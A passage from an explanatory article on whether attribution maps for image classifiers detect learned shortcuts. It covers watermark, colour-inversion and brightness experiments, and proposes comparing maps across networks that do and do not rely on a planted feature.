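ratio = (mean of |aᵢ| over the watermark) / (mean of |aᵢ| over all pixels)

The table shows the ratio for cat photographs with the watermark. The watermark covers 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means that about 24% of the attribution is on it. Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP by averaging gradients, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two of LRP's rules.

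| Map | Tied | Balanced | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| The photograph itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The ratio in the same area was usually close to 1 without the watermark, but adding the watermark raised it to around 2 for most combinations of method and training data. The ratio was highest for networks trained on images without the watermark. For a balanced network, the edge filter gave the watermark slightly more weight than any attribution method did.

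Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data were tied or balanced explained at most 3%. The results were similar when the watermark appeared at random positions. Clark and colleagues conclude that how much a feature stands out in the test image affects attribution far more than what the network has learned does.

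They also considered whether the watermark received attribution because it acted as a suppressor. The balanced networks might have learned to subtract it, but networks that had never seen it could not have, and the ratio was higher in those networks. The watermark's novelty may explain some of that difference, but not the high ratios in networks that had seen it.

### Inverting the colours

The watermark brightens the image and adds edges, so either could attract attribution. To separate these effects, the researchers reversed the colour encoding so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. Each photograph still contained the same information, and newly trained networks were about as accurate as before.

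Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value can make the attribution depend heavily on how brightness is encoded. Suppose a pixel adds w · x to the class score, where x = 0.9 is its brightness. Gradient times input gives 0.9w. If the encoding is reversed, the pixel's value is x′ = 1 − x = 0.1, and the same function becomes w − w · x′. Gradient times input now gives −0.1w, so the absolute attribution is a ninth as large.

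With reversed colours, adding the watermark lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε after all three kinds of training. It also lowered the ratio for Integrated Gradients when the networks had seen the watermark in training, even if they had learned to use it. The watermark still raised the ratio for Deconvnet and LRP-αβ, as it did for the edge filter. Clark and colleagues infer that some methods respond mainly to the pixel values and others more to edges.

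For methods that compare the image with a baseline of zero, the test also changes the baseline's color, because zero now means white instead of black. A bright watermark differs greatly from black but little from white. The reversal shows that an arbitrary choice of encoding can decide whether a user notices a shortcut, but because the baseline also changed, it does not prove that these maps ignore the network.

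### Brightness instead of a watermark

The second experiment in *Feature salience* changed the brightness of whole photographs, so the planted feature had no position or outline. It used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO. The researchers stored each image as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the tied data, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. A third set had the same distribution of lightness in every image.

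The networks trained on tied data depended heavily on lightness. Their AUROC fell from 0.97 on tied data to 0.64 on balanced data. The researchers then measured how much of the attribution was on the lightness channel.

If a network uses brightness as a clue, dark images should provide evidence for "animal" and bright ones for "vehicle", so both should raise the attribution to lightness. Deconvnet came closest to this pattern. After training on tied data, it gave lightness slightly more attribution in both darkened and brightened images, but after other training it showed no noticeable difference. The other four methods gave lightness more attribution in bright images and less in dark ones, whatever the training. This gap was wider after training on tied data, especially with LRP-αβ, so the network influenced the maps somewhat.

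### Did the networks ignore the watermark?

Attribution on the watermark would be a clear error only if the watermark did not affect the output. It evidently did affect the output of the networks trained without watermarks, whose AUROC was 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on tied ones. If the watermark only covered part of the picture, it should lower AUROC about equally in the balanced and tied tests. The lower value on tied data, where most watermarks are on dogs, suggests that the watermark shifted the networks' outputs towards "cat". The high ratios for these networks may therefore be partly faithful, although the networks had learned nothing about watermarks.

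The balanced networks are a better comparison. Their AUROC was nearly the same on all three test sets, so the watermark did not consistently favour either class. It could still have raised the class score for some photographs and lowered it for others. Clark and colleagues did not report how much each score changed when they added the watermark, which would have shown whether this happened.

Taking absolute values may also hide a difference between networks. Suppose two watermark pixels have attributions of +2 and +2 in one network and +2 and −2 in another. The average absolute attribution is 2 in both, but the signed sum is 4 in the first network and 0 in the second. A network that uses the watermark as evidence for "dog" might produce attributions with a consistent sign, as in the first network. The researchers used absolute values because they wanted to measure general importance rather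 than support for one class.

The 3% figure also understates the effect of training. It pools photographs with and without the watermark, including many where training makes little difference, and the watermark's own large effect adds to the total variance. For cat photographs with the watermark, LRP-αβ had an average ratio of 2.11 after tied training and 1.77 after balanced training. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.35 across photographs, so the averages are almost one standard deviation apart. Among these photographs alone, the kind of training would explain nearly a fifth of the variance.

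The watermark alone predicted the label correctly only 80% of the time, so the network could improve its accuracy by also using the animal. A perfect link between watermark and label might have produced a larger difference. The study also covered only five methods with default settings, on small networks with three convolutional layers, and did not include Grad-CAM or occlusion. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of networks. They defend the default settings by arguing that users seldom have a known answer to tune a method against.

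A bright watermark on a map is poor evidence of a shortcut, although the results do not show that these maps are independent of the network. A user who sees a ratio of 1.8 cannot tell whether the network learned to use the watermark, and LRP-αβ typically gave a ratio of 3 on networks trained without watermarks. This also weakens planted-feature benchmarks that compare methods only with an evenly spread map, as Zhou and colleagues did with their watermarks.

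### Comparing networks on the same image

A better test keeps the image fixed and changes the network. Let A(f, x) be the attribution on the planted feature for network f and image x. Suppose it is the sum of a part c(x), which comes from the image alone, and a part n(f, x), which depends on the network. If f₁ uses the feature and f₀ does not, then

A(f₁, x) − A(f₀, x) = n(f₁, x) − n(f₀, x)

Subtracting A(f₀, x) from A(f₁, x) cancels the part of the attribution that comes from the image alone. A centre dot or an edge filter therefore scores exactly zero, however conspicuous the feature is. BAM's comparison of an object network with a scene network follows the same logic. If the image multiplies the attribution instead of adding to it, one should compare the ratio of A(f₁, x) to A(f₀, x) with 1.

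In the cat photographs with watermarks, subtracting the balanced result from the tied one gives 0.34 for LRP-αβ, 0.21 for LRP-ε, 0.17 for both Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, and 0.02 for Deconvnet. These differences are small but in the right direction. Subtracting the result for networks that had never seen a watermark instead makes all five differences negative. The comparison network should therefore have seen the feature in training, but without it predicting the label.

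Balanced training alone does not guarantee that f₀ ignores the feature in a given image. One should measure the effect directly:

r(f, x) = class score with the feature − class score without it

The test is most informative on images where r is large for f₁ and close to zero for f₀. On these images, the attribution on the feature should be clearly higher for f₁. The test also requires several networks trained in the same way from different random starting points, to show how much maps vary between them.

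A series of networks gives a finer test than a single pair. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a series to test methods that score concepts instead of pixels. It trains eleven networks, each with a different rate of a planted shortcut in its training data, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. It measures each network's reliance on the shortcut by comparing accuracy with and without it. As reliance rises, attribution to the real concepts should fall. TCAV, which had tracked the importance of dogs well in BAM, showed no significant correlation with measured reliance (0.27 on one dataset and −0.42 on the other). But with only eleven networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 in size to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

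The same idea can help find a real shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares attributions for image regions across the network under test, a baseline network and a network trained to predict a sensitive attribute. For brain scans, it uses an atlas of 95 regions. The network under test may be using the same information as the attribute network if it ranks the regions in a similar order and the baseline does not.

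A developer who suspects that an X-ray classifier uses side markers could train a second version on images with the markers assigned at random, then compare the two networks' maps of the same X-ray. This requires access to the training data and a guess about which feature to randomize. Swapping the marker on that X-ray and measuring how much each network's score changes would show whether the difference between the maps matches a difference in how much the networks rely on the marker.
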